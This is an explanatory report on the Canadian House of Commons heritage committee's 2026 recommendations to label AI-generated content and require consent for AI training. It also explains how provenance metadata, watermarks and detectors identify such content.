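# The Canadian House of Commons heritage committee's call for mandatory labels on AI-generated content

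## What did the committee study, and what force does its report have?

On 14 April 2026, a committee of Canada's House of Commons asked the federal government to require labels on content generated by artificial intelligence (AI). The request appears in the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage's *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on the Creative Industries* (2026), a report on how AI is affecting writers, musicians, actors and filmmakers, and the businesses that sell their work. Lisa Hepfner, the Liberal member of Parliament (MP) who chairs the committee, presented the report to the House that day, according to the House's official record, *Journals No. 102* (2026). The committee can only advise, so its report does not oblige the government to act or any platform or broadcaster to label content.

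Two days later, *AI content should be labelled, heritage committee says*, a story by Anja Karadeglija (2026) for the news agency The Canadian Press, opened with the labels and left consent for AI training to the last paragraph. The committee put copyright first. Its lead recommendation calls for, among other things, requiring AI developers to get creators' prior consent to train on their works, while labels are Recommendations 3 and 4 of 13. Geist (2026), a University of Ottawa law professor who had testified at the hearings, was therefore criticizing the copyright proposal, not the labels, when he wrote that the lead recommendation "risks making the situation worse".

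### What goes into a model, and what comes out

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. To build it, a developer first gathers an enormous number of examples, such as books, news articles, photographs and recordings. For a text model, the training program hides the next word of a passage, has the model predict it, compares the prediction with the real word, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. After a vast number of these corrections, the model can produce fluent text. Image and music models often learn similarly from a different exercise, such as restoring a picture that the program has obscured with random noise. The finished model is a large file of numbers rather than an archive of the works, although models sometimes reproduce pieces of their training material almost word for word.

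Copyright lawyers call the copying step text and data mining (TDM), which means copying large amounts of material so that software can find patterns in it. The question about inputs is whether a developer may do this to a novel or a song without permission or payment. Patrick Rogers, head of the recording industry association Music Canada, told the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage that unauthorized copying of this kind is "infringement – full stop". Rachel Curran, head of public policy at Meta, disagreed, arguing that Meta's models extract facts, statistics and patterns, which in the company's opinion copyright does not protect.

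Labels apply to the finished song and let listeners find out that a machine made it. A government could require them without changing copyright law. Under the committee's proposal, a song from a model trained entirely on licensed recordings would still need a label, because it is still AI-generated. The label would not show whether the composers whose music was used to train the model agreed to that or earned anything from it.

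For artists, the two complaints are connected. Several witnesses objected that developers had taken their work for free and that the resulting material then competes with them on the same platforms. This probably explains why witnesses so often asked for "transparency" about both training data and synthetic outputs. The two issues are still worth separating because the evidence and legal obstacles are different for each.

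### Who the committee heard

A standing committee is a permanent group of MPs from several parties whom the House assigns to one area of government. The heritage committee covers the Department of Canadian Heritage, which is responsible for culture. Under the House of Commons' *Chapter XIII — Committees*, from an older annotated edition of the standing orders, such a committee may study its department's laws, policies and spending, and nearly anything related to them. It may also send for people and documents. It can choose its own subjects, as the heritage committee did for this study.

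Those rules also give the chair to the governing party, the first vice-chair to the Official Opposition and the second to another opposition party. The committee that produced the report had five Liberals, four Conservatives and one MP from the Bloc Québécois, which runs candidates only in Quebec. A committee chair votes only to break a tie, so the Liberals needed the Bloc's Martin Champoux or at least one Conservative to carry a recommendation.

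The members agreed to the study on 22 September 2025. They held seven meetings on it between 6 October and 5 November, heard 43 witnesses and received eight briefs. Much of the testimony came from songwriters' and publishers' associations, performers' and directors' unions, and the collectives that license works for many rights holders. Academics, a research institute and a few technology start-ups also appeared. Meta sent two people and was the only large developer of generative models to testify. Seven of the briefs came from organizations in publishing, film, music or news, and the eighth came from the provinces' council of education ministers.

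The committee wrote that about half of the witnesses saw potential for AI to improve creativity or efficiency, while the bulk of the testimony expressed "profound concerns". Those proportions describe the views of people who came to the hearings, not those of Canadian artists in general, and still less those of audiences, whom nobody surveyed for the study.

The testimony was more mixed than the summary might suggest. Rogers, who was blunt about training, also gave two examples of what he called AI at its best. Universal Music Group had used it, with Brenda Lee's approval, to make a Spanish version of one of her songs, and Warner Music Nashville had used it to help Randy Travis record again after a stroke damaged his voice. Eric Chan, a digital artist, compared AI to the printing press and said that a teenager in New Brunswick could now animate a short film without an expensive studio. But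 Tania Kontoyanni, who chairs the performers' union Union des Artistes, described artists discovering albums they never made, released under their names, with their images and in their style.

According to the minutes in the House of Commons' *CHPC Committee Meeting*, the committee adopted an amended draft of the report at its 28th meeting, which *Canadian Heritage Committee in 2026* (2026), from openparliament.ca, dates to 24 March. Members also chose the title, asked for a government response and set a deadline of 3 April for dissenting or supplementary opinions. The minutes contain no counted vote, only the words "It was agreed", so they don't show which members wanted which recommendation, or how strongly.

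### The 13 recommendations

The Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage's *List of Recommendations* follows no very obvious order. Grouped by subject, it comes to this:

- Copyright (1 and 11): apply the Copyright Act to AI-generated content, make developers disclose the works they train on, require prior consent for training, and work out how much human involvement an AI-assisted work needs before it can have copyright.
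- Labels (3 and 4): require visible labels on content made wholly by AI, and set up a framework for marking work that people made with AI's help.
- Advice (5 and 6): add at least two members from the cultural community to the government's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, and have the council create a working group on culture.
- Canadian capacity (2 and 7): invest in Canadian-owned data infrastructure and AI tools, and keep supporting the national research institutes.
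- General approach to regulation (8): regulate the harmful outcomes of AI and leave the technology itself alone.
- Skills and money (9 and 10): write a national strategy for AI literacy, and direct cultural funds and tax credits towards human jobs and human-made content.
- Underrepresented communities (12 and 13): support collections of cultural data that include them, and fund their creators and entrepreneurs.

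The lead recommendation is structured around ART, a slogan that creators' groups brought to the hearings, which stands for authorization, remuneration and transparency. It calls for consent before training and disclosure of training sources, but makes no separate demand for remuneration. The assumption, which witnesses from the music and publishing industries spelled out, is that developers who need permission will have to negotiate licences and pay for them.

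The part about applying the Copyright Act to AI-generated content is harder to interpret. The committee's stated aim, "to guarantee copyright protection", could mean protecting artists against AI output that imitates them, or giving the output itself a copyright. Recommendation 11, on the threshold of human involvement, only makes sense if it is still undecided whether AI output can be copyrighted.

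Recommendation 8 is also in some tension with the rest. A consent rule for training governs how developers build the technology, however it is later used. The labelling rule would cover all AI-generated content, even a harmless jingle. Undisclosed AI content may mislead audiences, so it seems reasonable to treat it as a harm in itself, which would reconcile the labels with Recommendation 8. The consent rule is harder to reconcile unless unlicensed copying counts as a harm, which is what the two sides dispute.

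### The Conservative members' supplementary report

The Conservative members attached a five-page supplementary report that makes four points. The first three are that Canada is already succeeding in AI, that AI offers opportunities to Canadians in the creative sector, and that overregulation puts Canada's success at risk. The fourth is the principle in Recommendation 8, in nearly the same words. The Conservative members may have persuaded the committee to include it, though the published minutes do not show who proposed it.

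The Conservatives' argument about overregulation starts with investment. They wrote that Canada has to stay welcoming if it wants more founders to build companies there, as Alexandra Kearney, a scientist who co-founded the Edmonton company Artificial Agency, chose to do. They quoted Geist on the danger of making companies see Canada as "not AI-friendly". Their main example of a law gone wrong is the Online News Act, under which large platforms pay news organizations. Rudyard Griffiths, publisher of the news site The Hub, told the committee that outlets receiving money under that law cannot stop Google from copying their subscriber-only articles for use in its AI.

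Kearney gave the other example. During consultations on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, an earlier federal bill that never became law, she heard someone propose regulating reinforcement learning. She pointed out that the term describes a way of posing a problem, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, so a rule against it could have covered years of university research. The Conservatives concluded that legislators should consult technical experts when they draft AI laws.

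These are fair warnings about careless drafting. They are weaker evidence that any particular proposal in the main report would drive investment away, because the Conservatives did not estimate what a rule would cost or go through the recommendations one by one. They also chose their witnesses selectively, as none of the ten people they quoted spoke for a creators' union or a copyright collective.

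The Conservative members did not mention labels or the consent requirement, although their general warning about overregulation fits the consent requirement rather well. Their silence on labels does not necessarily mean support. They may have had no objection, or may have felt that the warning already covered labels. A supplementary opinion adds to a report, while a dissenting one disagrees with it, and the Conservatives headed theirs "supplementary". Yet their colleague Kevin Waugh, presenting the text in the House on 14 April, called it "a dissenting report" and spoke of "some concerns" with the committee's work, according to the transcript at openparliament.ca (2026). Under the standing orders, either kind of opinion is an appendix and not part of the report.

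### What the government owes the committee

The committee's one means of pressing the government was to request a "comprehensive response" under Standing Order 109, which it did. The government then has 120 days to table a response, or formally place it before the House. Under the Government of Canada's *Guidelines for Preparing Government Responses to Parliamentary Committee Reports* (2023), the count starts the day after the committee presents its report, so the deadline was 12 August 2026. Until the government responds or the 120 days run out, no MP may move concurrence in the report, the motion by which the full House endorses it.

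The government's response could come after the deadline, which falls in August, when the House is normally on its summer break. The guidelines allow ministers either to file a response with the Clerk during a break or to table it on the first day back, though waiting carries some risk if Parliament is recalled early. There is a precedent in the same committee's first three reports of this Parliament, which were presented on 24 September 2025 and answered 124 days later, on 26 January 2026, according to the committee's work page on the House of Commons site.

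A government that ignores the deadline breaks the rules. Speaker John Bosley upheld a complaint about this in 1986, in a ruling collected in the House of Commons' *Selected Decisions of Speaker John Bosley 1984*. The guidelines also warn officials of a possible charge of contempt of Parliament. But the standing order contains no procedure for dealing with a missed deadline, and an election would cancel the duty to respond.

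The committee also cannot dictate what the government's response contains. Ministers may answer each recommendation separately, deal with several together, or send the chair a general letter, and successive Speakers have declined to judge whether a response was comprehensive enough. Cabinet has to approve the text, but according to the guidelines, departments do not typically use these responses to seek authority for new policies or programs. Even after a favourable response to Recommendation 3, labels would therefore remain voluntary until the government made a law or regulation requiring them.

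## Which content would have to carry a label?

In Recommendation 3, the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage asked the government to require that "all fully synthetic or AI-generated content" carry a standardized label that the public can see and understand. The requirement would apply across "all relevant sectors", including digital platforms, broadcasters, public institutions and cultural organizations. In Recommendation 4, the committee asked for a framework for labelling work that people make with AI's help, using metadata (data attached to a file), digital watermarks (signals in the content that software can detect) or other technical means. The framework should also clearly distinguish such work from content made entirely by AI.

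The government would "require" the first kind of label, but Recommendation 4 does not clearly require the second. The committee wrote that labelling of AI-assisted work should be "systematic", which sounds compulsory, but also that the framework should "enable" artists and institutions to disclose their use of AI, which sounds optional. The committee also left unclear whether audiences would see this second label. It is supposed to be "easily identifiable", but people normally need software to read metadata or detect a watermark. Recommendation 4 could therefore describe anything from a mandatory on-screen notice to a voluntary file format.

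### What the witnesses asked for

At the first hearing, on 6 October 2025, Dave Anctil, an AI researcher affiliated with the International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI and Digital Technologies, argued for labels in his opening statement (House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage, *Evidence*, 2025). His examples included The Velvet Sundown, a "band" with millions of plays on Spotify whose members one person had made up, and Tilly Norwood, a synthetic actress from the studio Particle6. He said the law protects professions such as medicine and engineering, but no professional standards reserve art for artists, so the market decides who counts as an artist. He argued that labels would at least let the public make an informed judgment, and would also help against misinformation. He thought the government could create the rules "very quickly".

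The questions that followed make this look optimistic. Bernard Généreux, a Conservative MP, asked whether David Myles, a Liberal member who had been a songwriter for 20 years, would still be an artist if he made his music with AI. Anctil said yes, if Myles used his own data and had an artistic intention. Généreux then asked about himself, a man with no musical background using tools that anyone can get, and Anctil said no. AI might have done the same share of the work in both cases. Anctil's view of what an artist is is coherent, but it depends on the person's intentions and on whose recordings went into the model, and a platform can't detect either from the song.

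Several other supporters of labels asked only for labels on work made wholly by AI. Marie-Julie Desrochers, who directs the Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions, a group of about 50 organizations, told the committee that transparency about the use of AI was really about "works generated exclusively with AI", and that artists should be able to use it as a tool. The Songwriters Association of Canada's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of Music Creators* (2025) calls for "clear consumer labelling" of wholly AI-made work. During Parliament's study of the bill that contained the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, Music Canada had asked for labels on "solely AI-generated images and videos", especially those that impersonate someone, according to a transcript at openparliament.ca. These requests support Recommendation 3 but give much less support to systematic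 labels on AI-assisted work.

The Screen Composers Guild of Canada (2025), which represents English-speaking composers for film and television, also backed labels. According to the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage's summary of its brief, the guild cited surveys in which consumers said they prefer works by real humans. People can act on that preference only if they know which works humans made, so the surveys are a decent argument for labels. They are weaker evidence that labels would change what people listen to.

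Geist's support came with more conditions than the committee's summary suggests. He was worried about "AI slop", or low-quality machine-made material, in video, and about poorly crafted AI-generated news. He said such content "should be properly identified", which would make original human work more valuable. The committee quoted that part but left out his next sentence, in which he called for work with the news, video, music and AI sectors to develop appropriate transparency measures (House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage, *Evidence*, 29 October 2025). He had also just warned that restrictions on using AI are unrealistic and may do harm. His testimony supports identifying AI content, but not clearly through one mandatory label for all of it.

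### What the committee left open

The biggest gap is the lack of a threshold between AI-generated and AI-assisted content. "Fully synthetic or AI-generated" could be two names for the same thing, or "AI-generated" could be a wider category that includes, say, a human-written article with an AI illustration. The first reading is more likely, because Recommendation 4 contrasts AI-assisted work with content "generated entirely by AI". But a person nearly always contributes something, even if only by typing the prompt and discarding bad versions. If any human contribution exempted content from Recommendation 3, almost nothing would need a label. "Entirely" presumably means that nobody wrote, performed or substantially reworked what the audience receives, but the committee did not offer that test or any other. It asked the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence to work out how much human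 involvement copyright should require, but did not ask anyone to do the same for labels.

One member, Myles, raised this difficulty at the first hearing, asking when AI stops being a tool and becomes the craftsman. Maryse Beaulieu of Copibec, a Quebec collective that licenses written works, replied that it would depend on the facts of each situation. Courts can settle copyright disputes that way, but a music service has to decide as each file arrives, and it receives a great many files. Véronique Guèvremont, a law professor at Laval University, told the committee that AI generates more than 10% of the tracks published each day on some music platforms.

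Recommendation 4 also sets no minimum level of AI assistance. Paul Fogolin of the Entertainment Software Association of Canada described game developers who use AI to draft early ideas for characters' dialogue or make quick visual references for background textures. The finished game may contain none of that output. Adrian Capobianco's company, BILI Social, uses AI to polish the text of social media posts. If all of this counts as "assistance", a large part of professional work would need the label, and the label would soon stop being informative.

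The committee left the question of who applies the label to future guidelines on the responsibilities of producers, broadcasters and "technical intermediaries", a term it did not define. The term might mean hosting companies, distributors, AI developers or all of them. The choice matters because the person who generated a song knows how they made it, while the service that publishes it may have only an audio file. The Songwriters Association of Canada's *The S.A.C. Urges Government To Adopt Principles That Respect Music Creators* sets out principles that would require developers to provide a method to identify or detect AI-generated content. The Screen Composers Guild also signed those principles, according to Fair Trade Music International's *Canadian government urged to protect music creators when regulating AI*. This requirement seems sensible for large commercial generators, but it would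 do little about models that people run on their own computers or developers abroad who ignore Canadian rules.

Neither recommendation mentions private users or foreign services. A video posted on a public platform is probably covered, since platforms are on the committee's list, but the duty to label it could fall on the platform or the person posting. "All" would also include an AI picture in a family group chat, which the committee is very unlikely to have intended. Foreign services are harder to leave out, because witnesses complained largely about Spotify, Amazon and other foreign companies. A rule for Canadian businesses alone would miss most of what prompted the recommendation.

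The committee named no penalty and no body to enforce the rule. The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission, the federal broadcasting regulator, would be an obvious choice for broadcasters, but it does not supervise museums or book publishers. A single rule for all the sectors on the list might need several regulators or a new one.

There are no exceptions for satire or art, although the committee could have modelled one on the Copyright Act, which lists parody and satire among the purposes of fair dealing, the rule that permits some uses of works without permission. Some satirists would object that a label gives away the joke, but satire can also mislead once it loses its context. Lisa Hepfner, the committee's chair, recalled that AI had pointed people to an article from the parody site The Beaverton as proof that Prince Edward Island's clocks were out of step with the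 rest of the country. Under Recommendation 3, the article would have needed no label because a person wrote it. The AI answer would have needed one, but the label "AI-generated" would not have shown that the claim about the clocks was a joke.

### Four cases

The clearest case is a song generated from a short prompt typed into a music service. If the melody, words and singing all come from the model, Recommendation 3 applies, and the "visible" label would have to be spoken on the radio. If the user writes the lyrics or records a guitar part over the result, the song would fall under Recommendation 4, where the label may be voluntary or hidden in the file. A producer could therefore easily avoid the visible label by making such a contribution. Neal McDougall of the Writers Guild of Canada warned the committee of a similar tactic in copyright, where companies could add a human just to make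 AI output eligible for protection.

A film with a digitally de-aged actor is clearly not "fully synthetic", since people wrote it, performed it and shot it. Under the plain meaning of "assistance", it would fall under Recommendation 4. But a notice that the film was "made with AI assistance" would be just as true of a film in which AI had only corrected the colours. A label could instead identify the scenes concerned, perhaps in the credits. However, a single shot in an otherwise conventional film might be wholly generated, and the committee did not say whether "content" means the shot, the scene or the whole film.

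Suppose next that a reporter writes an article in English, software translates it into French, and an editor corrects the translation. Most of the French sentences came from a machine, but people supplied the facts and structure and did the final check. Recommendation 4 looks like the better fit. Readers might want to know about the translation in case it contains mistakes, but they already have someone to hold responsible. Vicky Mochama of PressForward, which represents independent news outlets, said its members answer for every word they publish and are legally liable for their reporting. The committee made no allowance for this editorial responsibility. The case also matters beyond newspapers because the committee's list includes "public institutions", and federal ones publish in both official languages. If a corrected machine translation counts as AI-generated, visible labels could appear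 on many government pages.

The hardest of the four cases is an audiobook in a cloned voice, used with the narrator's consent. An author wrote the book, so the work as a whole is not fully synthetic, but AI produced all the sound. Recommendation 3 requires a visible label if the recording counts as the content, but Recommendation 4 applies if the book does. The first interpretation seems better, because a listener who recognizes the voice will assume that its owner read the book aloud.

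Consent makes no difference under either recommendation. The Screen Composers Guild separately proposed banning AI systems from using artists' voices and likenesses without their express consent, but none of the 13 recommendations mentions voices or likenesses. A label could show both that the voice is synthetic and that the narrator agreed to it, which would distinguish the audiobook made with consent from an impersonation, but it would not show how freely the narrator agreed. Tania Kontoyanni of the Union des Artistes said that producers of dubbed films were asking for contract changes that would let them model performers' voices, and that performers who refused lost the work.

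### Visual effects and freedom of expression

Motion Picture Association-Canada, which represents major film studios, asked for a "nuanced, context-specific approach" to labels. According to the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage, the association warned in its brief that requiring labels for "low-risk activities", such as visual effects, might infringe freedom of expression and make the result less pleasant to watch. The association also listed in the brief the tasks it had in mind for AI, from colour correction and removing blur to aging or de-aging an actor.

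The studios' argument is a good one, although they have an obvious interest in making it, since they use these tools and would have to keep track of them. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects expression, and a compulsory notice forces filmmakers to say something they would rather leave out. A government may limit this freedom if it can justify the limit as reasonable. That should be fairly easy for a realistic fake news clip, where the notice may stop people from believing something false. It is much harder when a film uses AI to make an actor look younger, because viewers know they are watching fiction, and filmmakers already did this with make-up and older software without telling anyone.

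Supporters of labels answer that the burden depends on where the notice goes. A line in the credits or on a streaming service's information page would barely interrupt viewing. That answer works for Recommendation 4, which leaves the form of the label open. But Recommendation 3 requires a visible label, and an artist who makes entirely AI-generated short films could reasonably object to a permanent notice across the picture.

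### Do the labels regulate harm or technology?

The witnesses behind Recommendation 8, the call to regulate harm and not technology, meant different things by it. Curran, of Meta, said that governments should regulate how people use the technology, and noted that impersonation and fraud are already illegal. Kearney, of Artificial Agency, said that they should regulate harm and "not use". A labelling rule regulates use, because it applies when someone publishes the content and leaves developers free to build whatever model they like. So it is the kind of rule Curran described, but it fits Kearney's view only if publishing without a label is itself harmful.

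John Illingworth of the Association of Canadian Publishers told the committee that Amazon's Canadian site was selling a "slew" of supposed biographies of Mark Carney, the prime minister, and that many of them appeared ahead of Carney's own book in searches. He said buyers cannot tell a properly researched book from slop until they have paid for it. Fraud law may not help them if the listing contains no outright lie. With a label, buyers would know before paying that a book was AI-generated, and anyone who still wanted it could buy it. Governments require food companies to list ingredients for much the same reason, without waiting for a particular product to make someone ill.

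The problem with Recommendation 3 is that it would label content according to how it was made, regardless of its effect on people. An accurate biography written by AI would need a label, while a worthless one written by a person would not. Nor would a video faked with ordinary editing software, though it could deceive just as many people. Stephanie Enders of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute advised the committee against "horizontal" regulation of AI, meaning one set of rules for every application, and preferred to adapt each sector's existing rules. Recommendation 3 takes the horizontal approach by calling for a single label across all relevant sectors.

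The argument from slop may also weaken with time. Wyatt Tessari-L'Allié, who runs the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, told the committee that AI would eventually produce works that make human ones look quaint. If so, the label would no longer warn people of poor quality. The case for it would rest on people's wish to know whether a human made something, which is a legitimate interest, but not everyone would call it protection from harm.

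Recommendation 4 is harder to reconcile with Recommendation 8. One of its stated purposes is "to protect the value of human creative work", which is closer to supporting artists economically than to preventing harm. Anctil would probably disagree, because he regards synthetic performers as unfair competition. But his complaint was about products that replace artists, and most AI-assisted work comes from artists themselves.

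The government could bring the labels closer to Recommendation 8 by requiring them only where audiences might otherwise be misled. The song by an invented band would still need a label, and so would the audiobook if listeners would assume that the narrator had read it. The de-aged actor would not need one, and neither, probably, would the translated article if the editor had really checked it. This would also meet most of the studios' objection. But somebody would have to judge what audiences are likely to believe about each item, including the very large number of uploads on a large platform.

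## How can AI-generated content be marked and recognized?

Before a music service can apply either of the committee's labels to a song, it has to know how the song was made. It can ask the uploader, or it can check for provenance metadata in the file or a watermark in the sound, the two techniques the committee named in Recommendation 4. Metadata and watermarks are present only if an AI tool or its user added them. The service can also run a detector, software that estimates from the sound alone whether a song is AI-generated. Detectors work on unmarked files too, but they sometimes flag human work.

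For the visible label in Recommendation 3, a platform or publisher also has to read the result and display a notice. Some AI companies avoid this step by drawing a mark on the picture itself. Snapchat puts a small ghost icon on its AI images, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026), and Meta adds a visible mark to photorealistic ones. But software cannot easily read such marks, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), so platforms can hardly use them to sort millions of uploads.

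### A signed record in the file

The leading standard for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, gives the example of a camera that signs each photograph, and an AI image generator can do the same. After producing a picture, the generator's software:

1. writes statements about the file, including a list of actions such as "created" or "edited", and identifies any action that an AI system carried out;
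2. calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that would come out differently if even one pixel changed, and adds it to the statements;
3. signs the result with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds;
4. stores the statements and the signature in the picture file.

A viewer's software later recalculates the hash. If it differs from the stored one, the picture has changed since the signing. The software also checks the signature with the signer's public key, a number that anyone may have and that matches only that private key. If the signature is valid, nobody has rewritten the statements. Finally, the software checks whether the signer's certificate, which ties the key to a company or product, comes from an issuer on C2PA's trusted list. Certificates expire, but a time-stamp from a trusted outside service keeps the record valid afterwards, as C2PA (2025) explains in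 a white paper.

C2PA's list of actions suits Recommendation 4 fairly well. If someone takes a photograph and then alters it with an AI tool, the file can carry a record of both steps. For a picture made wholly by AI, the record would show an AI system at the first step and can include the prompt. But C2PA does not measure how much a person contributed, so it cannot supply the missing threshold between AI-generated and AI-assisted content.

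A valid signature also doesn't make the statements in the record true. C2PA says the check covers only whether the record is intact and whether its signer is on the trusted list. Insecure software can sign a false statement. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) discusses another limit, which is that a genuine record can leave out an important edit.

In practice, the bigger weakness is that files easily lose their records. Resizing or converting a picture changes the data, so the hash no longer matches, and a screenshot is a new file with no record. Platforms' upload systems also often remove or invalidate these records, according to *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026). C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record elsewhere and put a watermark in the picture that links to that copy.

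### A pattern in the choice of words

Text copied from a chatbot into an email loses its metadata, so a durable mark has to be in the words themselves. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to do this. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary at each step. The watermarking software uses the previous token to start a random-number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The software then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, and the model chooses as usual.

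Each new token produces a new division of the vocabulary, so no word is always green and readers notice nothing. The model tends to pick a green word when it has several good options, but the small bonus for green words makes no difference when only one word will do, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

A checking program that knows the recipe can rebuild all the lists and count the green tokens, without access to the model. It then calculates

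z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the passage, γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, and g is the number of green tokens in the passage. A writer who doesn't know about the lists will still use about γT green tokens by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation around that average. So z is the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds γT.

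Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green each time, and the program counts 130 green tokens. Chance alone would produce about 100. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1, so the count is about 4.2 standard deviations above that average (z ≈ 4.2). Kirchenbauer and colleagues treat any passage with a z above 4 as watermarked, a threshold at which the test wrongly flags about 3 human passages in 100,000. Shorter passages provide much weaker evidence. If 13 of 20 tokens are green, the share is still 65%, but z is only 1.3, which could easily be due to chance.

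In the experiment, the watermark was usually much stronger than in this example. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a small language model write about 500 passages of 200 tokens each from news-like prompts. On average, 159.5 of the 200 tokens were green, which gives a z-score of about 8.4, and the test caught 98.4% of the passages. The passages it missed were mostly predictable text, often text that the model had memorized.

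Moderate editing does little harm to the watermark. If a text has 1,000 tokens, all of them green, and an editor who doesn't know the lists replaces 200 of them, about 200 tokens turn red, because each replacement also changes the list for the next token. The text still has a z-score of about 19.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a related method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. As Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains, a random number normally settles low-stakes word choices, such as whether to call the weather "overcast" or "grey". The watermark replaces that number with one that depends on a secret key and the preceding words. Anyone with the key can later test whether the word choices match it. Anthropic gives the same warnings about short and factual passages, and adds that a complete rewrite removes the watermark.

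The watermark roughly measures who chose the words, not who is responsible for them. A translation by Claude carries the mark because the model chose every word, so the translated news article from the previous section would test as marked even if an editor had carefully checked it. If Claude only corrected the grammar of a human text, there may be too little to detect. Anthropic also says that a positive result cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. A text watermark therefore cannot settle the choice between Recommendation 3 and Recommendation 4.

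Coverage in Canada is uneven too. Anthropic marks text from its supported models worldwide, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, extended its marking to text in October 2026 but announced this only for the European Union, in an update to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). ChatGPT text may therefore reach Canadian readers unmarked.

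Watermarks are also hard to verify without the company's help. Anthropic offers its checking tool to regulators, media, fact-checkers and some other organizations, but not yet to the general public. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to find out from prompts and replies alone whether Claude was watermarked. Ten versions of a published test all failed to find a mark in a model that Anthropic says has one. A redesigned test found a suspicious pattern in that model and none in two presumably unmarked ones. However, the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set beforehand, because the model refused 44% of the requests and refused some test items more often than others. A Canadian regulator enforcing a marking duty would probably need the company's watermark key or access to its checking tool.

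The Government of Canada's 2026 consultation paper, *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, describes text watermarks as "brittle and easy to remove" and marks on images, audio and video as comparatively mature. The criticism of text watermarks is fair for short or rewritten text, but the evidence for them is considerably better when someone copies a long article unchanged.

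### A pattern in the pixels or the sound

Images and recordings have more room for a hidden signal than text does. A program called an encoder changes many pixels or sound samples by amounts too small to notice, and a matching decoder checks for the resulting pattern. The pattern extends across the whole file, so the decoder may still find it after the file has lost some detail.

Google DeepMind's SynthID family includes a watermarking system for images. According to *SynthID-Image* (2025), it adds the watermark after an image is generated, so a company can use it with any image generator. OpenAI added SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to supported audio in July. Its images also carry C2PA records, because a record holds more information but a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. OpenAI runs a public page where people can check a file, but it warns developers that a "not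 detected" result does not rule out AI, since the file may have lost its marks or come from another company's model.

No watermark design can maximize sound or picture quality, the length of the hidden message and durability at once. A watermark in a song most needs to survive compression, which nearly every streaming service applies. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) compared three audio watermarks, AudioSeal, WavMark and DeltaMark. After MP3 compression to 32 kilobits per second, well below normal music quality, decoders still found AudioSeal and DeltaMark in 100% of marked recordings and WavMark in 96.7%. With AAC, another common format, at 64 kilobits per second, the rate was 100% for all three.

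Newer "neural codecs" damage watermarks more because they use an AI model to rebuild the sound from a compact description. One such codec, DAC, was tested at three settings. At the most damaging setting, detection fell to 55% for AudioSeal and to zero for WavMark, but was still 96.5% for DeltaMark. With a different neural codec, however, DeltaMark's detection rate was only 6.9%. A rule that simply required "a watermark" could therefore lead to very different results depending on which one a company chose.

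Audio watermarks also differ in how well they survive extreme MP3 compression. *CRAW* (2026) tested six at 8 kilobits per second and scored them on F1, which accounts for both missed marks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The paper's new method, also called CRAW, scored 0.99, AudioSeal 0.86 and WavMark 0. Researchers who introduce a new watermark may choose tests that suit it, so the older methods' scores are perhaps more useful here.

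In a small test in September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded AI-generated images and videos to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, then downloaded what they could (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). Most of the original metadata was gone. The signals that survived were those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools can read, presumably the watermarks.

All these tests concern accidental damage. People can often remove a mark deliberately, and others may forge one to make a human work look machine-made. Watermarks and metadata are most useful for content whose makers don't mind if others identify it as AI-generated.

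### Detectors and false alarms

A detector is a classifier, a program trained on many human and AI examples to tell the two apart. It needs no key and no cooperation from the AI company. Text detectors such as Pangram pick up on habits of phrasing, and Anthropic mentions that AI models often use the word "quietly". Sound and image detectors look for traces that generators leave. These traces vary between generators, so developers have to update detectors as new models come out.

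Even a very accurate detector can cause trouble when most of the content is human. Suppose that a music service receives 100,000 songs, of which 10,000 are AI-generated, roughly the share that Véronique Guèvremont described to the committee. The detector catches 95% of the AI songs and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones:

- 95% of 10,000 AI songs is 9,500 correct flags, with 500 AI songs missed.
- 1% of 90,000 human songs is 900 false alarms.
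- Of the 10,400 flagged songs, 900 are human work, or about 9%.

So nearly one in eleven "AI-generated" labels would be wrong, even though the detector is right about 99% of human songs. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 songs were AI-generated, the same detector would flag 950 of them along with 990 human songs, so more than half the labels would be wrong. The platform can demand stronger evidence before it flags a song, which reduces false alarms but lets more AI songs through.

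Watermarks do better only if their own false-alarm rate is low. At the rate in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' text test, about 3 of the 90,000 human works would wrongly get a label. But DeltaMark's decoder wrongly reported a mark in 1% of unmarked recordings after AAC compression, a rate as bad as the imaginary detector's. Regulators would need to ask for the false-alarm rate as well as the detection rate.

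The 95% and 1% in the example are also hypothetical, and a detector that is accurate in the laboratory may be less accurate after platforms compress the files. *TrueFake* (2025) studied this problem by sharing 60,000 real and synthetic images on three social networks. The networks altered images differently. X, for example, did not resize or compress images of up to 768 by 768 pixels. A detector might therefore do well on one platform and poorly on another.

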